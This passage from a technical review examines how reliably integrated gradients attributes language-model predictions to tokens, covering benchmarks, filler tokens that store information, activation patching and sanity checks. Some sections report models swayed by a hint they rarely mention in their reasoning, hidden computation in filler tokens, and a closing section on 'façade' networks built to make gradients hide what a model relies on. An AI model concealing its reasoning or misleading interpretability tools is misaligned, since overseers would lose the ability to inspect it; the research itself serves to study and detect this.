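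Liu and colleagues suggest that the Gemma result may come from the architecture, because most of Gemma-3's attention layers attend only to nearby tokens. Their follow-up points to a different explanation. They repeated the whole benchmark with the same maps, but replaced removed tokens with padding tokens instead of zeros. On Gemma-3 4B, the win on translation disappeared, with 0.42 for integrated gradients and 0.43 for gradient times input. On Gemma-3 1B, the large deficit on LAMBADA also disappeared, with 0.81 and 0.80. But even random removal scored 0.63 on LAMBADA for Gemma-3 1B with padding, so the test barely separated any of the methods on that model.

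The deficit of integrated gradients on LLaMA-3.2 3B held up better. With padding, integrated gradients scored 0.77 on LAMBADA, while gradient times input scored 1.32. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence that averaging gradients along the path can make an attribution map worse.

That result applies to only one version of integrated gradients. Liu and colleagues scored each token by the length of its attribution vector, and did the same for gradient times input. Using the signed sum of the vector's components instead might have ranked the tokens differently.

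### Gentler ways to remove a word

A prompt with zeros or padding in it is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's confidence may fall partly because the input is unfamiliar. Two other studies tried to reduce this problem.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, compared nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Their two measures build on a test that randomly blanks out tokens, keeping each with a probability equal to its score. A method does better on the first measure if the prediction stays the same when high-scoring tokens are kept, and on the second if the prediction changes when those tokens are removed.

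They found that the original test rewarded maps for having high scores everywhere. On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while integrated gradients kept 18. The random map got 0.132 on the first measure and integrated gradients 0.089, at least partly because more of the review was left. Huang and Chan therefore raise all the scores in a map to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share π of the m tokens:

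$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

For example, scores of 0.81 and 0.01 average 0.41. With α = ½ they become 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. The researchers repeated the test for shares from 5% to 95% and combined the results.

After this correction, integrated gradients with 16 steps did better than random scores on the first measure, averaging 0.504 against 0.427 over five datasets on one model and 0.458 against 0.365 on the other. On the second measure, it did better on one model (0.864 against 0.779) and the same on the other (both 0.499). On both models, removing random words from short film-review sentences changed the prediction slightly more than removing the words that integrated gradients scored highest. Gradient times input was within 0.015 of integrated gradients in all four averages.

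Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. This is a problem for anyone who looks only at the darkest few tokens of a heatmap. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods put the top tokens in the wrong order or the models can't do the task with so little text.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, replaced the top-scoring words instead of blanking them out. A second language model chooses the replacements so that the text stays fluent but should get a different label. The test starts with the top 10% of tokens and goes up to 50%. If an attribution method has found the words that matter, fewer replacements should be enough to change the model's prediction.

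On versions of Gemma-2b trained for each task, integrated gradients needed 45.7% of the tokens on short film reviews, 43.3% on long ones and 43.8% on news articles. Random choice needed 44.6%, 43.8% and 44.0%, so integrated gradients did about as well as random choice in this test. Gradient length needed 33.4%, 31.0% and 42.6%.

These figures probably understate what integrated gradients can do. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran the method with only five steps from a zero baseline. They also explained the preference for one label over another by scaling each label's map to length 1 and then subtracting, which breaks linearity. In the earlier "Paris" example, "capital" and "France" scored 4 and 3 for "Paris", and 4 and −1 for "Rome". Subtracting directly gives 0 and 4, the correct map for the difference. Scaling first gives about −0.17 and 0.84, so "capital" no longer cancels. The only other method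 they treated this way, KernelSHAP, also scored about the same as random choice.

### Whole examples instead of tokens

The most favourable result comes from a 2025 workshop paper by Datta and colleagues on in-context learning, where a model applies the pattern from solved examples in its prompt to a new case. They report that integrated gradients reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction. Later examples generally got higher scores, which agrees with earlier findings from methods that don't use gradients.

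This result is compatible with the errors on single tokens. If a comma gets 2 points that belong to the word next to it, the comma's score is wrong but the total for the example is right. Only errors that move credit from one example to another affect the total. Liu and colleagues found inflated scores at the start of a prompt, but that kind of inflation can't have dominated the totals if later examples scored higher. The study also looks at which prompt formats suit the method best, so its favourable findings may not extend to prompts without such a regular layout.

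### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the tests score a map. Suppose a prompt has 1,001 tokens, and only one of them, a password, matters. Map A gives the password an attribution of 10 and every other token 0.05. Map B gives a comma 12, the password 10 and every other token 0.

| Test | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Is the password ranked first? | Yes | No |
| Share of credit on the password | 17% | 45% |
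| Is the password among the top 5%? | Yes | Yes |

A would score better on Bastings and colleagues' test, B would score better on Zhang and colleagues', and the two would score almost the same on a test that removes the top 5%. Only B would look odd to a reader. A low hit ratio and a good removal score are therefore both poor evidence of whether a heatmap will have a comma at the top.

The studies also implemented integrated gradients differently. The number of steps ranged from 5 to 1,000. Liu and colleagues ranked tokens by the length of their attribution vectors, while Bastings and colleagues used the signed sum of each vector's components. With BERT on long reviews, changing only the baseline from zero to the mask token raised the share of single planted tokens ranked first from 0.59 to 0.99. That increase is larger than most of the differences between methods in the other studies.

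The results also depend on the model, partly because models respond differently to damaged text. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh measured how often Gemma gave an altered film review a lower probability than 99% of the originals. When they replaced words with a mask or unknown-word token, this happened to more than 90% of the reviews with the general instruction-following version of Gemma, but to fewer than 2% with the version they had trained on film reviews. On the trained version, attribution methods ranked in much the same order whatever replaced the words, but on the general version, the rankings agreed with one another only when a language model had written fluent replacements. Most people now use general models, and for these a benchmark that blanks out words may partly measure how the model responds to blanks.

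There is no single rate at which integrated gradients credits irrelevant tokens. Its maps usually beat random ones, most clearly when a test covers a large part of the text. The evidence is weaker for the few highest-scoring tokens, which are the ones people read. Only the planted-word test counts wrong top tokens directly, and it used BERT, which is a poor stand-in for a current chat model. The mixed-paragraph test by Pramanik and colleagues, in which integrated gradients came second to last, is closer to a chat model because it uses left-to-right models. A more informative test would be to plant a single decisive word in such a model's training data and run integrated gradients with several baselines and enough steps to close the completeness gap.

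## When the surprising token really carries the effect

Known-answer tests usually count credit on a comma or a line break as an error. That credit can be correct, though, because a transformer can store information from other words at the comma's position.

### How a comma can hold a sentence

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it, with attention heads adding information from earlier positions. In "John hates parties,", the vector at the comma can therefore include the fact that John hates parties, and later positions can get this information from the comma without attending to "hates".

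A token's share of the vector at its own position shrinks quickly across layers. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) estimated that the median token contributed only 30.6% of that vector after the first layer.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) measured how much commas contribute to predictions in Pythia-2.8b, a small open model. In each story, one person loves something and another hates it, and the model has to predict how one of them feels. The test used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from another run and measures how the output changes. In this case, the other run used a story with the preferences reversed. Patching the whole preference phrases, including the commas, lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong answers by 75%. Patching only the words lowered it by 38%, and patching only the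 two commas by 37%. The attention weights stayed fixed throughout, so the model couldn't shift its attention to other tokens.

The punctuation mattered more when the preferences were farther from the rest of the story. When each preference ended in a period and the story continued immediately, patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases. With 22 irrelevant tokens after each preference, the ratio was 1.15.

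Commas also mattered in real film reviews. Replacing the activation at every comma with an average comma activation cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 81%. The paper estimates that nearly half of the model's use of sentiment passes through commas, but the share depends on the measure. Erasing the sentiment information at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, compared with 38 points for erasing it everywhere. It reduced the logit difference by 18%, compared with 71% for erasing it everywhere, so by that measure the commas' share is about a quarter.

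Not all models store information this way. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer logic questions, then set activations to zero either at the periods and question marks or everywhere else. The punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good answers in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of a DeepSeek model's 24, and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result may partly reflect the layout of the prompts, because the example prompt ends in a question mark and a left-to-right model normally produces its answer at the last position.

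### A hint that ends up in the indentation

None of these experiments used integrated gradients. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) used it in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, then checked the scores by intervening in the two fairly small open models they studied, Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B.

Each prompt describes a real moral dispute and asks whether its author is in the wrong. In one version, a hint comes just before the question: "I think the author is in the wrong but curious what you think." The hint lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma and from 72.3% to 62.5% for DeepSeek. The models seldom mentioned the hint in their written reasoning. A keyword search, checked by hand, found mentions of it in 4 of 500 Gemma responses and 113 of 500 DeepSeek responses.

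Two sampled responses differ in wording for many reasons, so Im and colleagues kept the response fixed. They ran the model over the same response with and without the hint and compared its next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows the more they differ.

They then trained a small network, the edit module, to close this gap. It sits after a middle layer of the model, where it computes an edit z_j from the activation at each position j and adds the edit to that activation. They trained the module so that the model, given one version of the prompt, would predict what it would have predicted from the other. For DeepSeek, the module closed 47.8% of the gap. A module trained to reproduce the other version's activations, rather than its predictions, closed only 20.4%, and for Gemma it could widen the gap.

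Integrated gradients divides the module's success among the edits. If ℓ(z) is the gap that remains with the edits z, the output to explain is U(z) = ℓ(0) − ℓ(z), the amount by which the edits reduce the gap. The score of the edit at position j is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = z_j \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{z_j} U(\alpha z)\, d\alpha$$

Im and colleagues approximated the integral with 16 steps. The baseline is no edits at all, which is simply the model's ordinary run.

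They took the top 5% of positions in each text by absolute score and listed the ten tokens that appeared there most often. The table shows how often each of these tokens reached the top 5% when it occurred.

| Gemma | Share in top 5% | DeepSeek | Share in top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-space indent | 29.5% | "wrong" | 34.1% |
| "wrong" | 29.5% | "user" | 28.0% |
| Bold marker | 23.3% | "A" | 26.4% |
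| Blank line | 23.1% | "author" | 22.8% |
| "author" | 13.5% | "in" | 16.2% |
| Line break | 11.3% | "for" | 13.3% |
| "in" | 11.2% | "the" | 9.2% |
| Apostrophe | 9.7% | "is" | 7.2% |
| "the" | 7.4% | Period | 5.3% |
| Period | 5.2% | Comma | 4.3% |

An average token reaches the top 5% in 5% of cases, and Gemma's indents reached it about six times as often. Periods and commas reached it no more often than average and are on the list only because they are common. In DeepSeek, they are the only filler tokens (tokens with little meaning of their own) on the list. High scores were therefore concentrated on filler mainly in Gemma, while DeepSeek's went more to words from the question.

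### Checking the scores against the model

Im and colleagues first tested the scores by ablation. In each response, they chose the five edits with the largest scores and five random ones, removed each in turn and measured how much the gap grew. The median rank correlation between score and effect was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Ranking the edits by size alone gave correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. The comparison somewhat favours integrated gradients, because its scores helped determine which edits they tested.

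Choosing five extreme cases and five random ones also makes a high correlation easier to get. If the top five scores are all positive and those edits all have larger effects than the random five, the expected rank correlation is 0.76 even when the order within each group is random. The medians therefore show that integrated gradients finds influential edits, but not that it ranks them accurately. When the researchers removed every edit in ten responses per model, the correlation was lower. They suspect that most scores are so close to zero that noise determines their order.

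They also tried RelP, which needs only one gradient and, like LibraGrad, treats the divisor in each normalization layer as a constant. Its median correlations were just 0.18 and 0.16. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* found that RelP usually beat 10-step integrated gradients at locating the neurons behind subject-verb agreement, so neither method is better for every task.

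Even a perfect ranking of the edits would describe the module rather than the model, because the module could have learned to write to positions that later tokens read even if the model doesn't normally keep the hint there. Im and colleagues therefore removed the module and patched the model's own activations from one version of the prompt into the other, at the question and at filler tokens. The filler tokens were line breaks and indents in the response for Gemma, and line breaks and punctuation for DeepSeek.

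Patching the filler tokens and the question together closed 16.2% of the gap in Gemma and 19.3% in DeepSeek. Patching only the filler tokens closed 11.4% in Gemma, and patching only the question closed 11.3% in DeepSeek. Across these tests, the effect was about 2.3 to 8.1 times that of patching the same number of random positions.

This is good evidence that part of the hint's influence passes through these positions, but more than 80% of the gap remained. Other positions may carry some of the rest, and later layers may still read the hint directly from the prompt. The study also covers only one hint and one kind of question.

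In one example, an author complained about a delayed flight in front of the flight attendants. At a single indent in Gemma's response, the module's edit imitated removing the hint. This edit made Gemma more likely to write about the attendants' poor "behavior" and less likely to write about poor "service". Someone who saw that indent highlighted on a heatmap would probably have dismissed it as noise.

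### Scores for activations and scores for embeddings

These scores are for changes in activations at a middle layer, whereas an ordinary token heatmap shows scores for embeddings. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* separates the two by splitting the network as F(x) = G(H(x)), where H computes one layer's activations from the input and G computes the output from those activations. An embedding map explains the whole network F, while an activation map explains only G.

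Here is a small example. Let x₁ stand for a hint and x₂ for a line break after it. The first half of the network copies most of the hint to the line break's position, and the second half reads mainly from there:

$$h_1 = x_1, \qquad h_2 = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2, \qquad F = 2h_1 + 10h_2 = 11x_1 + x_2$$

If both inputs go from 0 to 1, both activations do too, and integrated gradients gives:

| Scores for | Hint | Line break |
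|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 11 | 1 |
| Activations | 2 | 10 |

Both maps add up to 12, and both are correct. The information came from the hint, but most of it reached the second half of the network through the line break token.

The contrast is even sharper in Im and colleagues' experiment, where the response contains the same indents with and without the hint, so their embeddings don't change. An embedding map that compared the two versions would give each indent a score of exactly zero. A high activation score at an indent is therefore not a reason to expect or trust a high embedding score there.

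The model may still need a token at that position. If it can pass on the hint only when there is a line break to store it in, integrated gradients splits the credit between the hint and the line break, as it did with "France" and the start marker. The line break's share is then justified, but the score doesn't show what the model stored there.

Some studies have found that removing seemingly unimportant tokens can make a model less accurate. *LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) found that removing stopwords, articles and commas consistently lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, and on BABILong-4k, a test with long texts. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), removing one seemingly incidental token sometimes turned consistently correct answers into consistently wrong ones. Both results show that such tokens can matter, but they don't show that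 the tokens stored information, since removing a token also moves every later token and can leave the sentence ungrammatical.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) makes the same distinction between interventions. Changing an input token tests whether the model is sensitive to it, but not where or how the model uses it. Replacing the whole activation at one position locates the information without identifying which feature of that activation matters.

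There are also several ways to apply integrated gradients inside a network. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) introduced conductance, which keeps the usual path between two inputs and adds up the change in output that passes through a hidden unit at each step. A later version, IG-inputs, keeps the same path but multiplies the unit's average gradient by its total change. IG-activations moves the unit's own value in a straight line. If a hidden unit computes y = x², the output is y², and x goes from 0 to 1, then conductance and IG-activations both give 1, the full change in output. IG-inputs gives ⅔, so it does not satisfy completeness.

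Im and colleagues also interpolate activations directly, starting from an ordinary run of the model, which avoids the nearly empty inputs that cause problems near a zero baseline. Their results are encouraging for integrated gradients used this way, but they are weak evidence for heatmaps computed from a zero-embedding baseline.

### Sums held in rows of dots

Filler tokens can also hold the intermediate results of a calculation. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that small transformers could learn to use filler tokens with special training, but suggested that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from them. Larger models have since learned to use them without such training.

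In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) put filler (dots, counting sequences or letters of the alphabet) between a question and the place for its answer. On chains of simple equations, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 from 31.1% to 61.0% and that of Kimi K2 from 18.4% to 36.4%. Gains on some other tasks were much smaller. Filler before the question gave no gain. We would expect this if filler stores information about the question, because these models read from left to right and filler that comes first can't draw on the question.

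The attention weights suggest how the filler helps. Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 put as much as 15.8% of its attention on the question. With filler, this fell to 3–4% in the same layer, while 13–18% went to the filler. The filler tokens themselves attended to the question.

Brauer and colleagues could also read intermediate results from the activations at the dots. When the correct answer was the sum of two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, the first number appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, the two numbers still appeared but the sum did not.

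To test whether the model used these values, the researchers took pairs of questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" that added the same number to different facts. They copied the filler tokens' keys and values, which later tokens read through attention, from the first question's run into the second's. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions for the second. The model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

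They also checked which dots mattered. For the first of two facts, transplanting all the dots moved the other question's answer up 70 places. Transplanting only the dots at the 12 positions where that fact was readable moved it up 65, while transplanting those at the other 41 positions moved it by 12.

### Telling stored information from an artefact

More integration steps will remove numerical error from a period token's score, but not credit that comes from unnatural points on the path. That credit need not correspond to any effect when the token's activations in one real prompt are replaced with those from another. If the token stores information, the replacement should move the output towards what the other prompt would have produced.

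That direction distinguishes storage from an attention sink. Setting a sink's activation to zero can badly damage a model even if the sink holds no information about the prompt. Replacing it with the same sink's activation from another prompt should change much less. Chauhan and colleagues also tested this kind of swap, moving the activation at the first period from one prompt to another. In the DeepSeek model, the share of answers that matched the other prompt rose from about 20% to 60% at one layer. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect.

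Being able to read information from an activation doesn't show that the model uses it either. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked models to complete rhyming couplets. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the upcoming rhyme from the activation at the line break. But when they replaced that activation with one from a prompt with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The other models kept relying on the rhyme word itself.

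In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads. Patching only what those heads carried from the rhyme word to the line break produced the new rhyme in 57% of completions, while patching random sets of heads never did. This is stronger evidence than a high score at the line break, because it identifies how the information got there.

If filler tokens raise a model's accuracy, that doesn't prove they store intermediate results. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, found that filler raised accuracy in many of 13 models, by up to 13 percentage points. On one multiplication task with Qwen3-235B, the gain remained even when they stopped the filler from attending to anything before it. The filler couldn't have contained information about the question in that case, so the gain may have come from changed token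 positions or a different distribution of attention. An embedding attribution map could rightly credit those tokens, but it would be wrong to conclude that they stored intermediate results.

A finding in one model may not apply to another. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) tested open Gemma and Llama models for the planning at line breaks that an earlier study had reported in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one Gemma setup, intervening at the last token of the prompt raised the probability of the target word to 0.457, while the same intervention at any of the three line breaks left it at about 0.00000005.

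## Checks to run before trusting an attribution map

Running several checks together can rule out most explanations of a surprising score, though no single check can tell a correct score from an artefact. The table lists seven, roughly in order of how much work they take.

| Check | What counts as failure | Fault it catches | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| More integration steps | A large completeness gap, or a token score that keeps changing | Numerical error | Credit from unnatural points on the path |
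| Other baselines and seeds | The token loses its rank | Dependence on one baseline | Errors that all the baselines share |
| Noise floor | Tokens without any effect score just as high | Scores too small to mean anything | Real effects below the floor |
| Replacing tokens | Top tokens affect the output no more than random ones | Credit without effect | Tokens that duplicate each other |
| Random weights | The map stays the same | Maps that ignore what the model learned | Most errors in maps that do change |
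| Planted cue | The cue doesn't rank first | Faults in the whole procedure | Faults that arise only with natural text |
| Activation patching | Swapping the activation doesn't move the output | False claims about where information sits | Routes through other positions |

All seven checks use the same example, in which the review and all the numbers are invented. A language model is given "Thin plot, but I loved it. Sentiment:" and predicts "positive". The output to explain is the logit of "positive" minus the logit of "negative", which is 5.0. The baseline replaces the eight tokens of the review with zero vectors and keeps "Sentiment:". The output at the baseline is 1.0, so the scores should add up to 4.0. Each token's score is the signed sum of its components. With 50 integration steps, the full stop scores 2.7 and "loved" only 1.1.

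### More steps, then more baselines

The first check uses the completeness gap, which Captum returns on request. This means doubling the number of steps until the gap is below 5% of the correct total, then continuing to double it until no token's score changes noticeably. The extra doubling is necessary because errors on different tokens can cancel in the total.

| Steps | Full stop | "loved" | Other six tokens | Total | Gap |
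|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 400 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| 800 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 0.0 |

At 100 steps the gap is only 2.5% of the correct total, but the full stop's score is still 0.6 above its final value. Of the original 2.7, 1.2 was numerical error and the other 1.5 is what the formula assigns.

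With right-endpoint sums, a program can reuse stored gradients when it doubles the number of steps. The points for 50 steps are every second point for 100, so it only has to compute gradients at the 50 new points. The Gauss–Legendre rule, Captum's default, doesn't allow this because its points change with the number of steps.

Comparing rankings isn't a substitute for comparing scores. Achara and colleagues also compared the full attribution vectors e and e′ from two calculations:

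$$\frac{\lVert e - e' \rVert_2}{\lVert e' \rVert_2}$$

The study allowed a median difference of at most 0.10. In the test where the token rankings had a correlation of 0.995, the vectors differed by 0.156, so the calculation failed this check. The study describes its limits as choices made for that work, not guarantees of quality.

The next check is to compute the map from other baselines and compare the tokens' ranks, since the totals will differ. In the example, the full stop ranks first with the zero baseline, second with the average embedding and fourth with 32 other reviews as references. "Loved" ranks second with the zero baseline and first with the other two. A token that matches its baseline automatically scores zero, but none of the 32 reviews has a full stop in the same position. Achara and colleagues recommend recording every position where a token matches its baseline.

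If the references are a random sample, one check is to repeat the calculation with a new seed and a new sample. For Llama-2-7B, Achara and colleagues used two extra seeds and also left out each of their three sets of references in turn. They required an average overlap of at least 75% among the 20 highest-ranked tokens.

If a token's rank changes with the baseline, that doesn't make either map wrong. Sarpong and Commey argue that dependence on the baseline is a fault only if the researcher doesn't name the baseline or presents the map as the only correct one. But "the full stop mattered most" isn't a fair summary of this example, because it holds for only one of the three baselines.

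### A noise floor

A score of 1.5 means little unless you know how high this procedure scores tokens that have no effect. You can measure this by inserting or swapping tokens in the prompt, such as adding a line break or changing "plot" to "story". If replacing one of these tokens in several ways hardly changes the output, its score is part of the noise floor.

If r of n such tokens score at least as high as the token in question, a token without effect would do as well in about

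$$\frac{r + 1}{n + 1}$$

of cases. The example uses 19 control tokens, spread over five variants of the review, and replacing any of them moves the output by less than 0.2. Two score 1.5 or more, so the full stop's score is one that a token without effect would reach about 3 times in 20, or 15% of the time. "Loved" does no better, with three of the 19 scoring at least 1.3. On this evidence, neither score shows that its token matters.

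The formula assumes that the controls are comparable to the token being tested. Content words are poor controls for a full stop, and so are tokens from the other end of the prompt if the map tends to give early positions higher scores. Some controls may also belong to a group of tokens that matter only together, which would make the noise floor too high.

When a clue spans several tokens, the controls should be the same length. In Achara and colleagues' calculation with 128 references, the planted test result ranked only at about the 40th percentile among eight-token stretches. They hadn't confirmed that the other stretches had no effect, so this compared the result with typical text rather than with a noise floor.

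### Replacing the top tokens and random ones

The most direct check is to replace each high-scoring token, measure how far the output falls, and do the same for an equal number of randomly chosen tokens. For a short prompt, this takes less computation than the map itself. If the claim is that a token affected the answer, this is the best check to run when there is time for only one.

Achara and colleagues set the embedding of the top token to zero and compared the resulting change in the classifier's uncertainty, which ranges from 0 to 1, with the average change for 20 randomly drawn tokens. Over 100 medical questions per model, zeroing the top token changed the uncertainty by 0.038 more than zeroing the random ones for SmolLM3-3B and by 0.045 more for Llama-2-7B, and both 95% confidence intervals exclude zero. The researchers considered only tokens with a letter or digit, so this test could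 not detect a false score on a full stop.

It also helps to calculate the rank correlation between scores and effects, over all the tokens or a random sample of them. Here are the results for the invented review, with each effect averaged over ten replacements:

| Token | Score | Fall in output when replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "loved" | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| "but" | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Comma | 0.4 | 0.2 |
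| "it" | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| "plot" | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| "I" | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Thin" | −0.4 | −1.1 |

Changing the full stop to an exclamation mark, a semicolon or a line break has an effect of only 0.1, far below the average size of 0.8 for all eight tokens. The full stop therefore fails the check, while "loved" clearly passes. The rank correlation is 0.57, which could look acceptable in a paper, but it would be 0.89 without the full stop. A decent correlation for the whole map therefore doesn't show that the top token's attribution is right.

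### Does the replacement itself cause the effect?

The usual objection to this kind of test is that the output may fall only because the altered text is off-distribution. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh largely avoid this problem by using fluent replacements instead of deletions. With the general instruction-following version of Gemma, deleting words made between 20% and 81% of film reviews less probable than 99% of the originals, depending on which attribution method chose the words. With fluent replacements from three editor models, the figure was between 1% and 11%.

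Even a fluent replacement can mislead if the editor chooses it to change the model's answer. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh tell the editor which label to aim for, so an editor asked for a negative review might replace the full stop in "I loved it." with "ironically". If the answer then changed, that would show the effect of the new word, not of the full stop. This matters less in their study, which compares attribution methods using the same editor. To test a single token, it is better to choose replacements without regard to the label, and to use several so that no one word decides the result. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also warn that an editor may change the answer by exploiting the model's shortcuts.

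### Tokens that cover for each other

Replacing one token at a time misses redundant tokens, such as two copies of one clue. Replacing them together can reveal the redundancy. If the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate effects, the model could still get the same information from the remaining tokens when only one was replaced.

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty background in the middle of an image, while scoring pixels by removing them one at a time did not. But when about 20 or more of each method's top pixels were removed together, the pixels chosen by integrated gradients changed the output more. The paper concludes that single removals better explain each feature alone, while integrated gradients better captures the effect of several features together.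 A token's surprising score can therefore be justified even if removing that token alone barely changes the output.

Testing every possible group is impractical. Eight tokens form 28 pairs and 255 groups of any size, and 100 tokens form 4,950 pairs. A better approach is to test groups that might jointly affect the output, such as all copies of a clue, all the punctuation or the five highest-scoring tokens, and compare each with random groups of the same size. In the invented review, replacing the comma and the full stop together lowers the output by 0.3, which is the sum of their separate effects, so neither mark compensates for the loss of the other.

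### Randomising the weights

An attribution map should depend on what the model learned in training. One way to test this is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and compute the map again. If the map looks much the same, it can't be explaining anything the model learned.

*Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, a workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), reported that networks with random weights gave maps similar to those of trained ones. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) disputed this result for integrated gradients, tracing it to two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had taken absolute values, which hid changes of sign. It had also included the black pixels of handwritten digits, about 80% of each image. With a black baseline, these pixels score zero in any network, so they make any two maps look alike.

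When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the rank correlation between the absolute scores fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. Multiplying the images by random numbers gave almost the same value, 0.424, so the remaining correlation came from the images themselves. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They stressed that this didn't prove the method trustworthy.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues randomised an image classifier's weights from the output layer downwards. The signed correlation between the original and new integrated gradients maps dropped to zero almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input, so the bird's shape stays visible even when the gradients are random. They also proposed training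 a second model on shuffled labels and comparing its maps with the original's. The shape of the input remained visible in that test too.

The result is different for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) repeated the test on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*. After randomisation, the median similarity to the original map was close to zero. They explain that embeddings have no visible structure like the outline of a bird, and that positive and negative components cancel when summed for each token. A map that scores each token by the length of its attribution vector loses that cancellation, so tokens with long embeddings could rank high in any network, trained or random.

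In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question how much the test proves. They point out that if a picture contains only one object, a trained and a random network may both highlight it, and both maps may look right. They designed tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, although it had failed the original test. They conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

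Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) show in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure noise scores extremely well on randomisation tests because it never resembles the original map. They also found that randomising one layer of an image network with skip connections left its outputs strongly correlated with the original outputs, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much. Transformers have similar connections, so anyone running the test on a language model should randomise all the layers and confirm that the output has changed.

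The result can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) reports a map whose cosine similarity to the original was still 0.963 after randomisation, although the top-scoring tenths of image patches in the two maps overlapped by only 11%, about what chance would give. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), another method's maps had a rank correlation of about 1.00 but scored only 0.45 to 0.56 on a measure of visual structure. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses absolute values and still finds integrated gradients among the methods whose maps change least on one image network. For token scores, the signed rank correlation and the overlap among the top few tokens are the most useful measures.

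*GeoXplain* (2026), which explains a weather model's predictions, treats both the completeness gap and randomisation checks as necessary but not sufficient, which seems right. In the invented example, 20 copies of the model with random weights rank the full stop first three times, close to the 2.5 expected by chance among eight tokens. The map therefore passes the randomisation check, even though its top token has already failed the replacement test.

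A complementary test is to change the weights without changing what the model computes, and check that the explanation stays the same. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) applies this idea to gradients with respect to a model's weights. Integrated gradients on embeddings passes this test by definition if the function is the same at every point on the path.

### A model built to mislead

Someone can also build a model whose gradients hide what it relies on. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, trained a small "façade" network to give every answer the same probability while having very large gradients at chosen tokens. They added its output g to that of an ordinary BERT classifier f:

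$$\tilde{f}(y \mid x) = f(y \mid x) + g(y \mid x)$$

The façade hardly affects the predictions but dominates the gradients. On film-review sentences, the combined model agreed with the original 99% of the time, but a version of gradient times input ranked the first word highest in 99.5% of sentences, up from 8.3% for the original. Another façade shifted credit to function words.

Integrated gradients was much harder to manipulate. The share of sentences in which it ranked the first word highest rose only from 2.2% to 2.8%. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, the share rose to 47.8%, with accuracy almost unchanged. On a task that involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same change raised the share only to 5.6%.

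Wang and colleagues attribute this resistance to implementation invariance, since the two models behave almost identically. That explanation is incomplete, because the models may still differ at the blended inputs along the path. The façade was trained to manipulate gradients at real text. An attacker who targeted gradients along the path instead might do better, as the comma example with its hidden term suggests.

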